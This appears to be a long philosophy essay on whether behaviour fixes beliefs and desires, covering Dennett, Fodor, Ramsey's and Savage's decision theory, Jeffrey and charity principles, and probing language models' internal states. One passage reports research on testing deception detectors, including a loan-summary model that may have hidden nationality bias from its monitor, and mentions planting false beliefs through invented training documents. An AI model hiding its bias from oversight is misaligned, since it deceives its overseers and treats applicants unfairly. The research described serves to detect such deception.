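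The same approach can help to show what an animal believes. Suppose an animal usually catches flies but sometimes snaps at a bit of bark blowing past. It may have mistaken the bark for a fly, or it may want anything small and dark. Dennett would ask why this behaviour evolved. If it evolved because it led to eating flies, snapping at the bark was a mistake. Bennett replies that we can often find out without knowing the evolutionary history. If the animal also hunts flies in other ways, and ignores every other chance to eat bark, then it wants flies. If it never encounters flies or bark in any other way, we may be unable to decide, but Bennett thinks this hardly matters as long as we can identify mistakes elsewhere in its life. His method should therefore reduce ties, though some could remain in isolated parts of an animal's behaviour.

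Ruth Garrett Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, thinks Dennett has the order of the stances wrong and that the intentional stance depends on the design stance. Suppose you can see one corner of a sheet of paper, and the ink marks on it match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. You would expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of Stockholm only if you thought somebody had drawn a map. Similarly, Millikan argues, a few sensible actions give us reason to expect more only if we assume that natural selection designed the creature to act sensibly. On her view, what a state represents depends on what selection or learning shaped it to do, and gaps in our evidence about that history don't make the history itself indeterminate.

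Millikan accepts that some contents are indeterminate. A sense organ could be a compromise between carrying two slightly different kinds of information, just as a peacock's tail is a compromise between flying and attracting a mate. There may also be no exact answer to whether the signal from a frog's eye to its tongue is about a fly, food or protein. But she thinks these problems are local and don't spread through all of a creature's attitudes, as they would if we could always make up for a change in one attitude by changing the others.

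This approach could provide a fact about Ruth that her umbrella choices don't reveal. Perhaps selection and learning have given her one state for tracking how likely rain is and another for registering how bad it would be to get wet. If so, whether she is gloomy or fussy could depend on how strong each state is. But showing that she has two such states would require evidence about how her mind works, and natural selection could have produced sensible umbrella-carrying without them.

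### Short and long interpretations

The philosopher Tyler Millhouse proposed a stricter test for real patterns in "Really Real Patterns" (*Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, 2021). He asks how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be able to translate the system's physical states into the states the pattern describes. As the Santa Fe Institute summarises his view, the more complex the interpretation has to be, the less real the pattern is likely to be.

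For the chess player in the Game of Life, the program would need general rules for reading certain groups of cells as pieces and moves. A program could also interpret the clouds over a field as playing chess, by listing every cloud shape with the move it supposedly stands for. But that program would have to contain the whole game, so the chess would come from the program, not the clouds.

This is a good reason to reject interpretations that need a new exception for every case, as the rabbit-part translation of "gavagai" seemed to. It helps much less in choosing between close rivals. A program for the bubble interpretation would need only the ordinary program and an instruction to cut off the world outside the bubble. The gloomy and fussy interpretations of Ruth could use the same program with different numbers in it. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. The choice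 of language makes little difference when one program is vastly longer than another, but it can change which is shorter when they are nearly the same length. The same problem arises for programs that try to infer human values by finding the simplest explanation of what people do.

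## Realists: facts inside the head settle the matter

Dennett thought that only sentences in Ella's brain could break the tie between Brown and Jones. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor held that people do have such sentences. On his view, we think in an inner language, often called Mentalese. Someone who believes that it will rain has a Mentalese sentence meaning "It will rain" in a state that works as a belief, and someone who wants rain has the same sentence in a state that works as a desire. Philosophers figuratively call these two states the belief box and the desire box.

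If Fodor is right, Ruth's neighbour merely lacks evidence. Ruth is gloomy if her belief box gives rain a high credence, and fussy if it gives rain a low credence and her desire box puts a very high value on staying dry.

### How an inner symbol gets its meaning

Fodor had to explain what makes an inner symbol mean one thing and not another, without relying on anyone's interpretation of it. The theory that a symbol stands for whatever regularly causes it leaves no room for mistakes. A mule painted with stripes can make someone think "zebra", so the symbol would mean "zebra or painted mule", and the person would be right to apply it to the mule.

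On Fodor's solution, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) summarise it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, painted mules trigger the symbol only because zebras do. If zebras stopped triggering it, painted mules would stop too, but zebras would still trigger it if painted mules did not. The symbol therefore means "zebra", and applying it to a mule is a mistake.

Another American philosopher, Fred Dretske, based his theory on information. Smoke carries information about fire because fire is very likely where there is smoke. On Dretske's theory, a mental state represents what it carried information about while the person was learning, so it is in error if it later occurs when that thing is absent. On Millikan's theory, what a state represents depends on what selection or learning shaped it to do.

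Quine's rabbit is still a problem for these theories. Whenever a rabbit triggers a symbol, so do its undetached parts, and natural selection could hardly favour detecting one without the other. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) says theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition and democracy. Theories based on how a state is used handle these concepts better, but they often leave content indeterminate. Many philosophers now combine the two, and Chalmers says nobody has anything close to a complete theory.

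### Knowing what we mean

The American philosopher John Searle thought that we can refute Quine without any theory of content. In *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987), he objected that Quine looks only at stimuli and responses and leaves out the speaker's thoughts. Searle said that if Quine's argument worked, it would make no difference to me whether I meant a rabbit or a rabbit stage (a brief slice of a rabbit's life), but I know that it does. He concluded that Quine had unintentionally shown that behaviourism about meaning is false.

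The British philosopher Simon Blackburn made a similar objection. In *Quine and First-Person Authority*, Hossein Khani replies to both on Quine's behalf. He argues that Quine never set out to preserve the ordinary notion of meaning, and that Quine couldn't simply drop his behaviourism about language because it followed from his physicalism.

This shows that Quine was consistent, but it gives Searle no reason to change his mind. Someone who is surer of what she means than of Quine's restrictions on the evidence can reasonably reject the restrictions. Quine could add that a translator can also reinterpret the sentence "I mean rabbits, not rabbit stages" when Searle says it. But Searle claimed to know what he means, not to be able to prove it to a translator.

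Searle's argument helps only partly with Ruth. She probably knows whether she expects rain, and if so, that is strong evidence that there is a fact about it. But she is unlikely to know by looking inward whether her credence is 0.6 or 0.5, or exactly how much she minds getting wet.

### The lookup table and the body run from Mars

Realists also argue that two things could behave exactly alike even though only one has a mind. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, considers the view that to be intelligent is to be able to respond sensibly to anything anyone might say. He imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit in an hour. When a judge types a remark, their machine finds a stored conversation that starts with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with all three lines and prints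 the fourth.

For an hour the machine would converse as well as an intelligent person, but it would only be looking up its answers. Block concluded that the intelligence in those answers was the programmers', and that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour. But he thought that if we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent because their minds processed information differently from ours.

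Nobody could build Block's machine. If the judge could choose among 1,000 remarks at each of twenty turns, the table would need 10⁶⁰ conversations, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. So anything we meet that talks this well must be doing something cleverer than looking up whole conversations, and its behaviour is good evidence of that. But Block's argument is about what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be possible.

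The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a similar case, in which a computer on Mars uses radio to control a human body that has no brain. The computer holds a list of what a typical human would do given any past history and present stimulation, so the body behaves just like a person. Peacocke said the body has no beliefs or desires and is "just a Martian marionette".

Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds this verdict debatable and argues that the Martians and the distance are distractions. He thinks our opinion of the body's mental life shouldn't change if we shrank the computer to the size of a brain and put it inside the skull. The body would still run on a list, much like Block's machine, so anyone who still thought it had no beliefs would have to be objecting to the list.

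### What interpretationism claims

Byrne also interprets Davidson and Dennett as holding that someone has a belief if and only if an ideal interpreter with the right information would ascribe it to them, and that we can know this just by thinking about what belief is. He compares this to the view that something is morally good if and only if an ideally impartial observer would judge it good. The interpreter can't start out knowing what the person believes, or the claim would be trivial.

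This account can't explain what beliefs are made of, because it relies on an interpreter who has beliefs of her own. It therefore differs from Lewis's project, which was to explain how the physical facts determine what Karl believes.

Byrne then gives counterexamples. Suppose you are walking alone in a forest, thinking about Quine, when you glimpse a rabbit in the grass. You give no sign of having seen it and soon forget it. You did believe a rabbit was there, because you would have mentioned it if you had met a hunter a moment later. But an interpreter watching your every movement would have missed this belief. We could tell her everything you would have done in other circumstances, but then she would no longer resemble anyone who interprets people by observing them. In another example, a man with extremely sharp senses correctly believes that nobody is observing him. No interpreter could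 discover this belief by observing him, because he would give it up as soon as she started watching.

Byrne thinks his objections together refute interpretationism, but he says they don't refute the view that a person's mental states depend only on how the person is disposed to behave. Dennett could give up the ideal interpreter and say that beliefs are patterns in what people do and would do, which is close to what he says in "Real Patterns". The forgotten rabbit would then no longer be a problem for him, but Block's machine would still be one, because it matches an intelligent person in both what it does and what it would do.

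### An inner sentence needs interpreting too

Dennett (1990) replies in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* that if neuroscientists found Mentalese sentences in people's brains, they would have a new text to interpret. That text would sometimes help them interpret the person. In his example, Paul scribbles "GRAND LEGS—SEIZE OURS!" just before he falls into a coma. Neuroscientists learn from his brain that he was writing in French, in which the words mean "large legacy, sixteen bears", and his rich uncle had just left him sixteen dancing bears.

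Dennett once had to umpire a baseball game, and on a close call he jerked up his thumb, which means "out", while shouting "Safe!" He couldn't say which he had meant. He went with the shout because he was better at talking than at hand signals, but anyone else could have reasoned the same way. If a brain scan had found both intentions written in the appropriate places, the scientists would have needed further evidence to decide between them, and that evidence would also have needed interpreting.

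Fodor could accept that there was no fact about what the umpire meant, just as Lewis accepted indeterminacy about the compulsive thief. But Fodor would deny that every inner sentence needs an interpreter to have a meaning. The rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age even if nobody counts them, and on a causal theory, inner symbols get their meaning in a similar way. Dennett's reply therefore succeeds only if the causes and functions of inner symbols do not settle what they mean.

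Dennett argued that a mental state's function doesn't settle what the state means, because no deeper fact settles what its function is. An obsolete mainframe computer can serve as a boat anchor, and its designers' intentions don't settle what it is for now. He thought the same was true of the products of natural selection. Millikan disagrees, since she thinks a state's history gives it a real function.

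### Looking inside language models

If inner facts settle what a system believes and wants, language models should be a good place to find them. A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots, and it produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers can record the activity of every unit inside the model and then rerun it with one unit changed, which nobody can do with the cells in Ruth's brain.

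Chalmers calls this project "propositional interpretability". Researchers have found patterns of activity that correspond to single concepts, but a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if researchers can identify the whole proposition, they still have to work out whether the model believes it or aims to make it true. Chalmers wants to define goals and representations broadly enough that even a thermostat has them, so that the project can proceed without agreement on whether machines have minds.

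His long-term aim is "thought logging", a system that would record all of a model's important attitudes as it works. In a game of chess, the log might list the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. This is Lewis's problem about Karl, but it starts from the facts about a computation instead of the physical facts.

Some philosophers expect such a log to be empty. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, start from the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". If a woman says this because she thinks she sees the animal, but it is a cricket bat, then what she said is false even if everyone else takes her to mean the cricket bat, because her intention settles what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models have no such intentions, so nothing settles what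 their sentences mean. But whether models have states that could settle meaning in this way is partly a question for experiments.

### What the experiments have found

In the best-known experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They never gave it a board or the rules, but it learned to make legal moves. They then trained a probe, a separate program that takes only the model's internal activity as input, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

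A probe can find information that the model never uses. So the researchers changed the model's internal activity so that it corresponded to a white piece on one square instead of a black one. The model then chose moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the model has inner states that track the board and guide its moves.

The experiment didn't show which concepts those states express, because the researchers had chosen the labels. Neel Nanda and colleagues later got very different results by labelling the pieces as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, so both give the same information about the board. If a much simpler probe works for one set of labels, Millhouse's test for real patterns would favour that set.

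Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to change a single belief in a language model. They found the part that mattered most when the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and altered that part so that the model placed the tower in Rome. According to Chalmers, the altered model would also generate advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The researchers had found something that controls the model's answers to certain questions. To call it a belief, we would have to assume that it also shapes the model's output when the same fact is tested in reverse.

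Other researchers have looked for a general pattern of activity that distinguishes statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false. Friedman and Duede (2026) review the results in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. An early probe trained on affirmative statements failed on negative ones. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then found a pattern in larger models that worked across several sets of statements, and they could make a model treat a true statement as false by changing that pattern. A later study found two patterns, one for truth in general and one that also depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negative.

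Friedman and Duede doubt that any of this identifies beliefs. A probe trained on statements labelled "true" and "false" may be detecting what experts widely believe, since that mostly coincides with what is true. It also can't distinguish belief from acceptance, which means treating something as good enough to act on. During a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. We would tell the two apart by checking whether the attitude changes when the stakes do, but existing probes are too crude for that.

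### Goals are harder to find

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, ran into this problem because they wanted to test programs that detect when a model is trying to deceive people. They needed examples in which they already knew whether the model was being deceptive, which meant knowing what it believed and what it was trying to achieve.

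If we know two of the three among beliefs, desires and actions, they explain, we can often work out the third. We know roughly what animals want, such as food, safety and mates, so we can infer from their actions what they believe. With a language model we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, and many combinations of the two fit its behaviour. If a model only converses, we can't even clearly separate what it says from what it does, so when it contradicts itself, we can't look at its actions to find out which statement it believes.

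One of their examples is a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have been hiding its bias from the program that monitored it, or it may just have acquired a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly, with no further aim.

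Smith and colleagues had hoped to avoid the problem by giving a model a belief themselves. Researchers can try to do this by training a model on invented documents that present a false claim as true. The model doesn't always come to believe the claim, especially if the claim is implausible, so researchers still have to check for the belief with the same methods they would use for any other.

Friedman and Duede found few attempts to look for desires inside models, but they discuss a study of intentions by a philosopher called Williams (not the one who developed the bubble puzzle). When a model writes a rhyming couplet, a representation of the last word can be active at least ten words or word-parts in advance and can influence the words leading up to it, which looks like planning. But a rival ending such as "cat" can keep influencing the line after the model has settled on "hat", and Williams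 took this to suggest that the model isn't committed to its choice as a person would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a plan B in mind, and the measurements fit both readings.

In some systems the goals are much easier to find. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe a simulated town called Smallville, whose inhabitants are programs built around a language model. Each has a file of English sentences recording its observations and goals. One began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the others and asked what they would like to do there.

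This arrangement very closely resembles Fodor's boxes. But the sentence about the party expresses a desire only because of how the rest of the program uses it. If the program treated the file as a list of things to prevent, the same sentence would express an aversion. Fodor could agree, since he also thinks that something is a desire because of what it does.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether models are disposed to act in the stable way that beliefs and desires require. Attributing beliefs and desires to programs that write software easily explains why they make plans, test their work and try again when something fails. But their goals come from the user's instructions, the programs Goldstein and Levinstein discuss remember nothing between sessions, and a small change of wording can change what a model does. Perhaps each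 session creates a new agent with its own desires, or perhaps a single desire to please the user explains all the variation. Goldstein and Levinstein expect realists like Fodor to be able to settle the question more easily than interpretationists, because researchers have complete access to what happens inside a model.

### Could two thought logs be equally good?

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, applies Quine's and Davidson's worry to thought logging. If rival sets of attitudes fit equally well, what a log contains will depend partly on its designers' choices. The abstract concludes that we must either find stricter rules or give up interpretationism.

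Chalmers supplements interpretationism with facts about what causes a model's inner states and what they carry information about. These facts should rule out many rival logs, but perhaps not all. Smith and colleagues give a small example of the indeterminacy that might remain. Someone arrives at work and says that he left his keycard at home. They doubt that there is a deeper fact about exactly which of several things he believes: that he left it in the bedroom, on some flat surface or in a coat pocket. This indeterminacy is fairly harmless, because he would go home to look for the keycard whichever of these he believed.

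Friedman and Duede propose starting with behaviour instead. Researchers would vary a model's training, instructions, tools and earlier conversation, observe what it does, and only then look inside for an explanation. They compare this to research on fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields. Scientists realised which signals came from prey only after watching the fish hunt, and this led them to the mechanism that filters those signals. Realists can accept this as advice about method, because it is compatible with the mechanism having been there all along.

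But even complete knowledge of what goes on inside the head might not separate belief from desire. Some programs learn by trial and error a single score for each action in each situation, and choose the action with the best score. If such a program were trained on Ruth's mornings, it might learn that going out without an umbrella after a certain forecast scores −1.8 on average. Nothing inside it would correspond to a credence in rain or to a dislike of getting wet. Another program might store the chance of rain and the badness of getting wet separately, and multiply them each morning. Both would take the umbrella on the same days, but only the second would contain a fact that settled whether it was gloomy or fussy. Whether Ruth's brain contains such a fact depends on which program it resembles more.

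## Whether choices can fix beliefs and desires separately

Ruth's umbrella choices reveal only one number, her credence in rain multiplied by how much she minds getting wet. Bets seem to separate the two, because an observer can choose the prizes. If Ruth will pay up to 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, the observer might conclude that her credence in rain is 0.6 and that she is gloomy.

In "Truth and Probability" (1926), Frank Ramsey called measuring belief by offering bets "fundamentally sound" but inexact. An extra pound may matter less to people as they get richer, some people like or dislike gambling for its own sake, and the offer of a bet may itself change someone's opinion. Ramsey looked for a better measure, but he didn't think strength of feeling could provide it, since we often feel nothing about what we take for granted. He thought a firm belief differs from a weak one in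 how far we would act on it.

### Ramsey's method

Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem*, reconstructs the method in four steps. The first uses a coin, as when Ruth didn't care which side won her tea and which won her coffee. That the coin lands heads must be "ethically neutral", meaning that it makes no difference to how much she likes anything else. If h is her credence in heads, and T and C are the utilities of tea and coffee, her indifference means that:

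hT + (1 − h)C = hC + (1 − h)T

Since T and C differ, h must be 0.5. Ramsey also assumes that her credences in heads and tails add up to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* points out.

Next, the observer uses the coin to compare differences in utility. If Ruth is indifferent between a bet that gives her W on heads and Z on tails and one that gives her X on heads and Y on tails, then their utilities satisfy W + Z = X + Y. So W is better than X for her by as much as Y is better than Z. Third, the observer makes a scale by assigning 0 to one thing and 1 to another, then repeatedly finding things halfway between, as cocoa was between tea and coffee.

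The last step is to calculate her credence in any other proposition. Suppose she is indifferent between a guaranteed outcome with a utility of 0.6 and a gamble whose outcome has a utility of 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Her credence in rain is then (0.6 − 0) ÷ (1 − 0) = 0.6.

This step is difficult because Ruth cares about rain. An outcome that includes rain also includes wet shoes, so the observer may have to add something to the prize to bring the outcome's total value up to 1. Ramsey assumed that suitable outcomes always exist, but Bradley finds this inconsistent with the rest of Ramsey's framework. Bradley instead assumes that, however bad rain usually is, it could come with something that makes the combination as good as any other possibility.

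### What a representation theorem proves

Ramsey also sketched a representation theorem, which begins with a list of conditions on preferences. Some look like demands of rationality, such as the ban on circular preferences. Others just ensure there are enough things to compare, such as the requirement that something lie exactly halfway between any two prizes. If Ruth's preferences meet all the conditions, there are credences and utilities for which she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The credences are unique, and the utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

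Strictly, this shows only that these numbers can describe her preferences. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2011 that it doesn't follow that she has those credences and utilities, or any at all. An interpretationist can reply that having them just means fitting the description, but then it matters a great deal whether only one description fits.

The American statistician Leonard Savage proved the best-known theorem of this kind in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He separated states of the world, such as rain and dry weather, from outcomes, such as winning a cinema ticket. He treated an action as assigning an outcome to each state. He derived exactly one set of credences from preferences among actions, but only by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state.

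### Two sets of credences, the same bets

Suppose we offer Ruth a choice between a bet and a paperback. The bet gives her a cinema ticket if it rains and a coffee if it stays dry. On the "steady" interpretation, she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely and values each prize the same in any weather. On the "moody" interpretation, she thinks rain is likely, but everything she might win matters four times as much to her in dry weather as in wet.

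| | Steady | Moody |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Credence in dry weather | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Utility of the ticket in rain | 8 | 8 × 0.625 = 5 |
| Utility of the coffee in dry weather | 2 | 2 × 2.5 = 5 |
| **Expected utility of the bet** | **4 + 1 = 5** | **4 + 1 = 5** |
| Utility of the paperback in rain | 4 | 4 × 0.625 = 2.5 |
| Utility of the paperback in dry weather | 4 | 4 × 2.5 = 10 |
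| **Expected utility of the paperback** | **2 + 2 = 4** | **2 + 2 = 4** |

We construct the moody interpretation by dividing the old credence in each state by the new one and multiplying every utility in that state by the result. For rain, the multiplier is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. Every product of credence and utility stays the same, so the choices don't change either. The method works for any new credences, as long as none of them is zero.

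Savage's conditions do exclude some ways utility might depend on the weather. In an example of Bradley's, hot chocolate is delightful on a cold evening but sickly on a hot day. Someone who prefers it to lemonade only in cold weather violates one of the conditions, and her choices would show this. But moody Ruth ranks the prizes in the same order whatever the weather and just cares less about all of them when it rains. Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that only the assumption that utility doesn't depend on the state rules out the moody interpretation, and that nothing in her choices supports that assumption.

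An example with two currencies, adapted from Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, shows how arbitrary the assumption can be. Suppose a pound will buy one dollar if the government falls and two if it survives. A trader is indifferent between winning £1 if the government falls and £1 if it survives. If we assume that a pound is worth the same to him either way, his credence that it will fall is 1/2. Given the exchange rates, he is also indifferent between $1 if it falls and $2 if it survives. If we assume instead that a dollar is worth the same to him either way, and that two dollars are worth twice as much as one, his credence is 2/3.

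Baccelli argues that Ramsey's coin doesn't avoid the problem. Ruth's indifference between the two gambles on tea and coffee also fits a credence of 1/3 in heads, if drinks matter twice as much to her after heads as after tails. Still, Ramsey assumed much less than Savage. It would be very odd if a coin toss affected how much Ruth enjoyed her tea, whereas rain could easily affect how much she enjoys a day out. But we know this from our experience of people, not from her choices.

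Choices can reveal more when the person can influence what happens, as the economist Jacques Drèze saw in 1961. Suppose Ruth is taking a driving test. With one set of prizes she practises a little and her credence in passing is 0.5, and with another she practises hard and it is 0.8. We want to multiply all her utilities by a if she passes and by b if she fails, and divide her credences by the same numbers to compensate. Her new credences must still add up to 1 in both cases:

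0.5/a + 0.5/b = 1 and 0.8/a + 0.2/b = 1

The only solution is a = b = 1, so no alternative fits. This assumes that practising is no burden to her, or always the same burden, and that how much she values a prize in each state doesn't depend on which set of prizes she was offered. Baccelli shows that the same reasoning can work for some people who can't influence events, if they don't maximise expected utility. A very cautious person might have a range of credences and judge each bet by the credence that makes it look worst, so the relevant credence changes from bet to bet. But if Ruth maximises expected utility and can't affect the weather, we can't tell from her bets on rain whether she is steady or moody.

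### Jeffrey's theory

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Davidson adapted, doesn't need Savage's assumption, because it assigns utilities, which Jeffrey called desirabilities, to propositions rather than to a separate list of outcomes. "I win a ticket and it rains" and "I win a ticket and it stays dry" are different propositions, so an agent can value them differently. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory, but the theorem doesn't in general give unique credences.

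Suppose Ruth's sister has applied for a job. Let X be the proposition that she gets it. Ruth's credence in X is 0.5, and the desirabilities of X and not-X are 1 and −1. If a proposition that is bound to be true has a desirability of 0, we can convert her numbers with a constant k:

new credence = old credence × (1 + k × old desirability)

new desirability = old desirability ÷ (1 + k × old desirability)

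| | Original | k = 0.2 | k = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in X | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Desirability of X | 1 | 0.833 | 1.25 |
| Credence in not-X | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Desirability of not-X | −1 | −1.25 | −0.833 |

The products are 0.5 and −0.5 in every column, and all Ruth's preferences stay the same. The same formula made her fussier and less gloomy in Davidson's unified theory. Here it leaves open whether she thinks her sister will probably get the job or probably won't.

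The formula doesn't change her credence in anything with a desirability of 0, such as a coin toss she doesn't care about. It also limits the value of k, because 1 + k × desirability must be positive for every proposition, or some of her credences would be negative. If there were no limit to how good or how bad things could be for her, only k = 0 would work, and her credences would be unique. But few people seem to have desires like that. Someone who did would give up almost anything to play a game in which the utility of the prize doubled with each toss of a coin until it landed heads, because the game's expected utility is infinite.

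### Can an interpreter rely on these theorems?

In *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021) use these results against interpretationists who think there is a fact about what someone believes and that the physical facts determine it. Their interpreter knows every physical fact about Karla, as Lewis's did about Karl. On this view, if Karla has a definite opinion about something, the physical facts and the principles of interpretation should together entail that she has it. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think the best argument for this entailment relies on representation theorems, and that every existing theorem fails in at least one of three ways.

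Jeffrey's theory leaves too much open. In Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's example, Karla compares two prospects, a successful career with snow in London and a successful career with snow in Copenhagen. She may think the second more likely, but they say that we can't tell this from her preferences. They overstate the problem slightly. If she finds the two equally desirable, the formula multiplies both credences by the same number, so the more likely one stays more likely. The order can change only if she cares where the snow falls. Their point still holds for Ruth's sister, and it is serious for Davidson, whose interpreter needs to know which sentences a speaker holds true before working out what they mean.

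Savage's theorem assumes too much about ordinary people. For every outcome, it requires an action that would produce that outcome whatever happened. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu reduced the requirement to two such actions. Even then, Karla would need preferences about an action that had the same result whether a meteorite killed everyone soon or humanity lasted another 200,000 years.

Other theorems need information that the interpreter can't get. The philosopher James Joyce added facts about which of two claims a person is more confident of, but those facts are part of what the interpreter is trying to find out. Another proposal adds preferences among conditionals. For example, Karla might rather learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken than that there will be beer if dinner is beef. We can offer her a choice between chicken with wine and beef with beer, but Hattiangadi and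 Stefánsson argue that no choice we could offer would reveal which conditional she would rather learn.

Someone who agrees with Quine could accept all this and conclude that Karla's opinion is indeterminate. Elliott defends Lewis differently, by arguing that Lewis never relied on the theorems. Lewis admired them, but he never claimed that preferences alone determine what people believe and want, and that claim isn't part of common sense either. The theorems give unique results only under idealised conditions, so Elliott takes them to show that preferences alone often don't determine beliefs and desires.

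Elliott also doubts that we can infer preferences directly from choices. Karl is cycling along a two-lane path when he sees another cyclist coming towards him in his lane. He would most like to change lanes, then to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and least of all to stop. To find out whether he prefers carrying on to stopping, we might take away the option of changing lanes. But taking away that option can change his beliefs. If he discovers that he can't change lanes, he may suspect that the other cyclist can't either, and stop.

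### What other evidence could add

On Elliott's reading, Lewis was interested in how Karl's behaviour would change with any evidence he might receive. Learning can separate the gloomy interpretation of Ruth from the fussy one, but it can't by itself separate steady from moody. Suppose Ruth hears a forecast that is three times as likely before rain as before dry weather. Her credence in rain rises from 0.5 to 0.75 if she is steady, and from 0.8 to about 0.92 if she is moody. On both interpretations, the bet is now worth 1.625 times as much as the paperback. Jeffrey's formula also still holds after learning. When Ruth learns that it will rain, her new preference between two things matches her old preference between those things combined with rain.

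A presumption about what her evidence supports, like the one in Lewis's principle of charity, can help. If everything she has seen and read suggests that rain is as likely as not, she is probably steady. She could be moody only if she had started out unusually convinced that it would rain.

Physiology might also help, since Lewis counted inner states and what they normally do in human beings among the relevant facts. An observer could measure how Ruth's body reacts when she wins a cinema ticket on a wet day and on a dry one. If she is moody, he would expect a much weaker reaction in the rain. But he would have to assume that the same reaction means the same utility in both kinds of weather, and rain might make her smile less without reducing her enjoyment.

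Another test uses a coin toss to settle both the weather and the prize. In the first gamble, heads gives Ruth rain and a ticket, and tails gives her dry weather and a coffee. In the second, heads gives her rain and a coffee, and tails gives her dry weather and a ticket. She is indifferent between the gambles if she is steady, but much prefers the second if she is moody, because it gives her the better prize when she can enjoy it.

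Nobody can offer Ruth these gambles, because nobody controls the weather. Jeffrey objected that Ramsey's method often requires this kind of pretence. Making her believe that a coin could bring rain would change the beliefs we are trying to measure. Bradley suggests asking her instead which possibility she would prefer to be true. This relies on her judgement of her own preferences, but she doesn't have to put a number on her credence in rain.

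Her neighbour can ask her because he knows what she means by "if", but a radical interpreter would first have to work out which of her words means "if". Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that Davidson's method for identifying logical words works only for words like "not" and "and", where the truth or falsity of the parts settles whether the whole sentence is true. The method can't identify the "if" that would separate her credences from her utilities, because the truth of a sentence containing that "if" doesn't depend only on whether its parts are true.

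## Charity or humanity: what the interpreter should assume

We couldn't tell from Ruth's bets on rain whether she was steady or moody, but an assumption about what her evidence supports could help. Davidson thought nobody could interpret anyone without a principle of charity, and Lewis revised the principle to allow for the life a person has led. Other philosophers have proposed further versions, which can lead to different conclusions about the same person.

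### From Caesar to the man in the garden

The philosopher Neil Wilson coined the name "principle of charity" in 1959 for a rule about proper names. Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, describes Wilson's example, in which we want to know whom a man called Charles means by "Caesar". Wilson's rule is to choose the person of whom the largest number of Charles's statements are true. Suppose Charles says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon and married Boadicea. Two of these statements are true of Julius Caesar and only one is true of Boadicea's real husband, so Charles means Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage. To apply the rule, we must already understand the rest of what Charles says.

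Quine cited Wilson in *Word and Object*, though he had expressed a similar idea before Wilson named it. His maxim was that a translation is probably wrong if it has people saying things that are "startlingly false on the face of them". He used it against the idea that some peoples accept simple contradictions, a view he attributed, in caricature, to the French anthropologist Lucien Lévy-Bruhl.

Wilson's rule allows any number of false statements, as long as no other candidate would make more statements true. Quine's rule applies to each statement separately and counts only obvious falsehoods against a translation. He later shortened it to "Save the obvious", and Gibson thinks he meant what is obvious to the translator's own community.

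However, what is obvious to a translator may not be obvious to the speaker. The American philosopher Richard Grandy allowed for this in "Reference, Meaning and Belief" (1973). In Gibson's version of Grandy's best-known example, you are at a party with Paul, who says, "John is a philosopher." The man near you is called Ron and collects stamps, but Paul has misheard "Ron" as "John" and "philatelist" as "philosopher". A philosopher whose name really is John is out in the garden, where Paul can't see or hear him. Paul has never come across him.

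If we maximise true beliefs, we should say that Paul has a true belief about the man in the garden. Grandy thought it better to ascribe "an explicable falsehood than a mysterious truth". We can explain how Paul came to have a false belief about Ron, but nothing could have given him a belief about the man in the garden. Grandy's interpretation also predicts Paul's behaviour better. If you ask him to introduce you to John, he will turn to the man beside him.

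Grandy's principle of humanity is that an interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires whose connections to each other and to the world are as similar to ours as possible. One such connection is that people form beliefs about things that have affected them, even if only through hearsay. Grandy thought we predict what people will do by imagining what we would do with their beliefs and desires, which works only if their attitudes are connected in the same way as ours.

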